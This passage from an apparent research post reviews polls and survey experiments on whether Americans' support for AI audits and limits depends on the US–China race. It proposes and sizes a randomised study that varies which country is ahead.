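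The proposal begins with a survey to find terms that researchers would accept. Its provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the post raises the question of whether Western researchers would still take part if the Chinese companies were left out. Asking American staff about both versions would directly test how much they insist on reciprocity from China. To test rank as well, organisers could ask each person what share of their peers would have to join before they did, both if their employer led and if it trailed. A researcher who answered 10% when ahead and 30% when behind would care about both rank and reciprocity, which a yes-or-no pledge would not reveal.

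The risks of joining the pledge would keep many people out. Those who signed could lose their jobs, and those on work visas might have only weeks to find another sponsor. Staff in China could face worse. A low count would therefore show only that researchers would not risk their jobs for a slowdown, not that they opposed one. An engineer who would never join a work stoppage might still welcome a law requiring audits, because it would apply to every company and nobody would have to risk a job for it.

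## What happens to answers when the lead is changed

Most polls and petitions record what people think given the current state of the AI race. A search of preprints found no experiment that changed which country respondents thought was ahead and then asked about audits, compute limits or release rules, though it may have missed one. Some studies come close, usually by warning respondents that China might take the lead.

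### Warning Americans that China might get there first

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment with 2,000 American adults, whom YouGov surveyed in June 2018. All of them read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in an "AI arms race". A control group read nothing else. Each of three other random groups also read one of these messages:

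- **Nationalist:** The United States should invest much more to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo by a national-security official, which put China on "a path to getting there first".
- **Risk of war:** The race could cause catastrophic accidents with cyber or nuclear weapons. The message quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI's dangers but thought that good management could make it benefit the world.

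Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The mention of safety standards is the closest the experiment came to asking about external oversight.

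| Message | People | Agreed with investing more in military AI | Agreed with cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The nationalist message was the only one about who might win, and it made little difference. Support for cooperation was 2.6 percentage points lower than in the control group. Support for military investment was also slightly lower, although the message called for more of it. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is about six points, so both could be due to chance. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only effects of about nine points or more.

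Zhang and Dafoe found one clear effect, which they described as a 27% decrease in agreement with military investment among people who read about the risk of war. A reader could easily take this for a fall of 27 percentage points, but the share who agreed fell by only 3.3 points. The 27% seems to describe the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If each "don't know" counts as an average answer, the published results give a score of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the group that read about war:

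(0.61 − 0.45) ÷ 0.61 = about 27%

This percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were worth 1 to 5 points, the average would fall from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The message probably changed some minds, since the share who disagreed with military investment rose from 13.8% to 19.8%, but "27%" makes the effect look much larger than it was.

The experiment is a weak test of rank because nobody read that the United States was behind. The nationalist message implied that the country was still ahead but could lose its lead. It also included a call for more spending, so any effect could have come from either part. Many respondents may already have believed its claims about China. In the same survey, 53% of a random half of respondents rated Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% of the other half rated American research that highly.

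Respondents' support for competition was also only weakly related to their support for cooperation. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. It was −0.12 among people who had read about the risk of war, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. An experiment should ask about oversight directly, because people who become keener to compete may not become less willing to accept limits.

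### Asking the same people twice

America's New Majority Project found a larger change in answers. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again.

| Preferred policy | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
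| Limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| The fastest possible development | 19% | 33% |
| Neither answer | 15% | 17% |

Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points, and the margin in favour of limits shrank from 47 points to 17. This is the best evidence that arguments about China can reduce support for restraint. But the poll had no control group that answered twice without the warning. Some people may have changed their answer because they had thought for longer, or because they took the repeated question as a hint to answer differently. Others may have kept their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the warning's effect.

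Researchers can use a control group to measure how much answers change just because people are asked twice. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered a plan to ask 2,000 people twice how much they value efficiency, safety and privacy in AI traffic management. Between the two rounds, 1,800 of them would choose between systems that offer different mixtures of the three. The other 200 would read a neutral text, so the researchers could subtract any change that comes from answering twice. If New Majority had used a control group and that group's support for limits had fallen from 66% to 62%, the warning would account for only 12 points of the 16-point drop New Majority found.

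An and Zhu's trial, AEARCTR-0018064 in the American Economic Association's registry, does not vary competition with China or include information about which country is ahead. Its method is useful, but its results will not show whether answers depend on who is ahead.

New Majority's warning was also one-sided, since its summary includes no opposing argument about the dangers of rapid development. Zhang and Dafoe found that a message about danger could push opinion the other way. Voters would probably hear both arguments in a real debate over an AI law, so the 14-point rise is better evidence of how an unanswered argument can change opinion than of where opinion would settle.

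Even if the warning caused the whole change, that wouldn't show that support depends on who is ahead. The warning described a lead that the country might lose, so people may have been reacting to the downside of limits. They may also have assumed that the limits would apply only to Americans, since 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement on AI. To test the effect of who is ahead, the pollster would have had to say that China was already ahead and keep the rule's downside and China's obligations the same.

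### Using DeepSeek's release as a test

News can change a whole country's view of who is ahead at once. DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was one chance to measure the effect. If a pollster had asked the same question about audits a few weeks before and after the release, the difference would give a rough estimate of how Americans react when a rival catches up. With 1,000 people in each poll and support of around 65%, the margin of error on the change would be about four points.

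The University of Maryland asked its question about an autonomous-weapons treaty before and after the release, and support fell by seven points. This is consistent with Americans becoming less willing to accept limits as China caught up, but the surveys were almost a year and a half apart, and a ban on weapons is very different from an audit of a company.

It would be hard to isolate DeepSeek's effect even with polls taken a few weeks apart, because Trump took office on the day R1 came out. Support for regulation might have changed because of the new president, the new model or both. Researchers could compare people who had heard of DeepSeek with people who had not, but people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways.

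### Comparing leading and trailing countries

The seven-country conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the rules but not who was ahead. Each respondent made nine choices between two proposed policies, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

Respondents chose a policy about 44% of the time when it put innovation first, gave authority to government and worked at the national level. Changing its aim to safety raised that figure by 12.5 points, to about 56%. Making it international instead raised the figure by only 2.9 points. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This fits the idea that people want other countries to join when the danger crosses borders.

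The preference for safety does not follow the order of countries in the AI race. It was strongest in the United States, which leads, and in the United Kingdom and Germany, which trail far behind. It was weakest in India and in China, the closest rival to the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The last column of the table adjusts for differences in respondents' age, education, income and other characteristics, including how risky they think AI is.

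| Country | Place in AI | Average support for regulation | Gap from the UK | Gap from the UK after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader | 5.40 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| China | Closest rival | 5.59 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| United Kingdom | Top ten | 5.54 | None | None |
| Germany | Top ten | 5.30 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| India | Top ten | 4.77 | −0.77 | −0.57 |
| Brazil | Outside top ten | 5.28 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
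| South Africa | Outside top ten | 5.07 | −0.47 | −0.24 |

The gap between India and the United Kingdom, which are both in the top ten, is more than twice as large as the gap between the United States and South Africa, so other national differences must matter a great deal. The comparison also depends on what researchers adjust for. China's average is slightly above the British one before adjustment, but below it and almost level with the American one afterwards.

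No adjustment can fully separate rank from nationality when only one country leads. Anything unusual about Americans, such as their distrust of government or the news they watch, could look like an effect of leading. China differs from the others in its political system, and its citizens may be more careful about what they tell a pollster. The estimates for some countries are also imprecise. In the United Kingdom, few people with little education took part, so each of their answers counts heavily. By a standard formula, the survey's 2,029 British respondents provide about as much precision as 440 people in a perfectly balanced sample.

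Public opinion in a country outside the race is also weak evidence of what Americans would want if they fell behind. Brazil has no lead to lose under strict international rules, which would mostly bind American and Chinese companies. Brazilians who support such rules are therefore more like customers who want a safer product than like Americans who would have to slow down their own industry. Finally, people may misjudge their country's position, as the conflicting American polls about who leads show.

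### An experiment that changes only the lead

A decisive study would ask people in the same country to consider different positions in the race. For example, a random third of respondents could read, "Suppose independent tests show that the best American AI models are seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones." Another third would read that the two countries' models were level, and the rest that the American models were seven months behind.

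The study also needs to vary whether China accepts the same rule. Half of each group would read that China had refused it, and the other half that China had accepted it and that international inspectors could check its compliance. If the second version didn't mention inspectors, many respondents would assume China would cheat, so the two versions would mean nearly the same thing to them. Three positions and two Chinese responses make six groups.

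Only the country in the lead should change between versions of the scenario. Every respondent could read, for example, that the rule would delay each new American model by one month. Otherwise, people who read that the United States was behind might imagine a more damaging delay, and the researchers would mistake support that depends on the harm people expect from the delay for support that depends on who is ahead. Every version should also describe the same dangers, because some people may think that a Chinese lead makes AI itself more dangerous.

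Respondents would then say separately whether they supported compulsory audits, a compute limit and a release rule, in random order.

Questions from earlier surveys can help measure other influences on these answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development and banning certain advanced AI technologies. Asking about trust and perceived risk before presenting the scenario would show whether a developer's rank matters more to some people than to others.

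Researchers should also ask respondents which country they think is ahead and how sure they are, because people who firmly believe that China leads may struggle to imagine an American lead. Asking this a week before showing the scenario would make it less likely to influence later answers. After the questions about oversight, researchers should ask which country was ahead in the scenario to see how many respondents noticed.

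A conjoint experiment could not easily vary which country is ahead from one question to the next. Someone who read that the United States was ahead and then that it was behind would notice the change and might adjust their answers to seem consistent, so each person should see only one ranking. Whether China accepts a proposed rule is easier to vary between questions because it can be one of the rule's features.

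### Changing what people believe

An imaginary scenario lets researchers describe an American defeat without lying, but people may react more calmly to a loss they are only asked to imagine. Zhang and Dafoe recommended research on how factual, unexaggerated information about American and Chinese capabilities affects public opinion. A second version of the study could do this by giving one group accurate evidence of American strengths and another group accurate evidence of Chinese strengths.

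Such articles would change only some people's beliefs, so the difference in support would understate how much those beliefs matter. Researchers can correct for this with a division:

effect of believing that China is ahead = change in support ÷ change in the share who believe it

Suppose the article about Chinese strengths raises the share who think China is ahead by 40 percentage points and lowers support for audits by 4 points. The estimate is then that believing China is ahead lowers support by 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points among people whose minds the article changed. This calculation assumes that the article affects support only by changing who people think is ahead. If it also makes them more afraid of China, the estimate includes the effect of that fear.

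### How many people the study needs

The sample size depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. Suppose support for audits is 65% when the United States is ahead and 60% when it is behind. A study usually aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40] ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)²

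The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The part in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary. The result is 7.84 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 people per group.

With three positions in the race, the study needs about 4,410 people. Varying China's response as well does not increase this number if the researchers only want the average effect of rank, because they can combine the two halves of each rank group. They need more people to test whether the effect of rank depends on China's response (an interaction), because that comparison involves four groups instead of two, and each group adds random error.

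| What the researchers want to detect | People needed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point rank effect on average | 1,470 for each of three positions | About 4,410 |
| A 5-point rank effect that vanishes if China accepts the rule | 2,900 in each of six groups | About 17,400 |
| A 10-point rank effect that vanishes if China accepts the rule | 730 in each of six groups | About 4,380 |

A sample of 17,400 is large but possible, since Gallego and colleagues surveyed more than 45,000 people about AI agreements. A smaller study could still detect a large interaction, though it might miss a smaller one that matters politically.

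Asking about three rules makes a false positive more likely, and a strict correction for this would raise the number of people needed for each position from 1,470 to about 1,960. Careless reading is a bigger problem. In Lundgren and Tallberg's American sample, 43.5% failed a demanding attention check. If that share of people ignored the scenario, an effect of 5 points among careful readers would shrink to 2.8 points in the whole sample, and the study would need more than 4,500 people for each position.

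A short scenario and a practice question would reduce this number. Researchers could also exclude careless readers, but only with a check placed before the scenario. Excluding people afterwards would make the remaining groups no longer comparable if the version with China ahead had held people's attention better.

### Which results would favour each view

The following invented percentages show how many people might support a rule in four of the six groups if everyone followed the same view.

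| View | US ahead, China refuses | US ahead, China accepts | US behind, China refuses | US behind, China accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight only while leading | 65% | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Safeguards even if the lead is lost | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Rivals must be bound too | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| A lead makes it safe to go first | 65% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Staying ahead comes first | 35% | 60% | 30% | 35% |

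People who put safeguards first would give similar answers in all four situations. People who mainly wanted rivals to follow the same rules would answer based on whether China accepted the rule, regardless of who was ahead. If support depended only on who was ahead, a change in the lead would reduce it by the same amount whether or not China accepted the rule.

The last two rows show why the study has to vary China's response. People who see a lead as protection would support a rule for America alone while it was ahead, but would want China to accept the rule too if America fell behind. People who put staying ahead first would most readily accept a shared rule that preserved an American lead, and would resist one that kept America in second place. If researchers averaged over China's two responses, the rank effects would be 12.5 and 15 points, and the two views would look almost the same.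 If they separated the responses, they would see that the first group's rank effect appears only when China refuses, while the second group's is largest when China accepts.

The groups in which the countries are level would test the idea that restraint is hardest in a close race. If support were 65% when people's own country is ahead, 50% when the countries are level and 60% when it is behind, a study without the level groups would find a 5-point difference and miss the 15-point drop. If support for compute limits fell while support for audits stayed the same, people's support would depend on who is ahead only for the rule that directly restricts how fast their side can advance.

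A result close to zero would be informative with a large enough sample. With about 1,470 people for each position, a study that found no difference between "ahead" and "behind" could rule out an average effect larger than about 3.5 points in either direction. Support could still rise among some people and fall among others, leaving the average unchanged, which is another reason to ask about trust, perceived risk and beliefs about the race beforehand.

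Running the same experiment in China would show whether people there react to losing the lead as Americans do, although some might hesitate to criticise their government's policy. The experiment could not test whether companies support rules that suit their market position, because ordinary people have no such position to protect.
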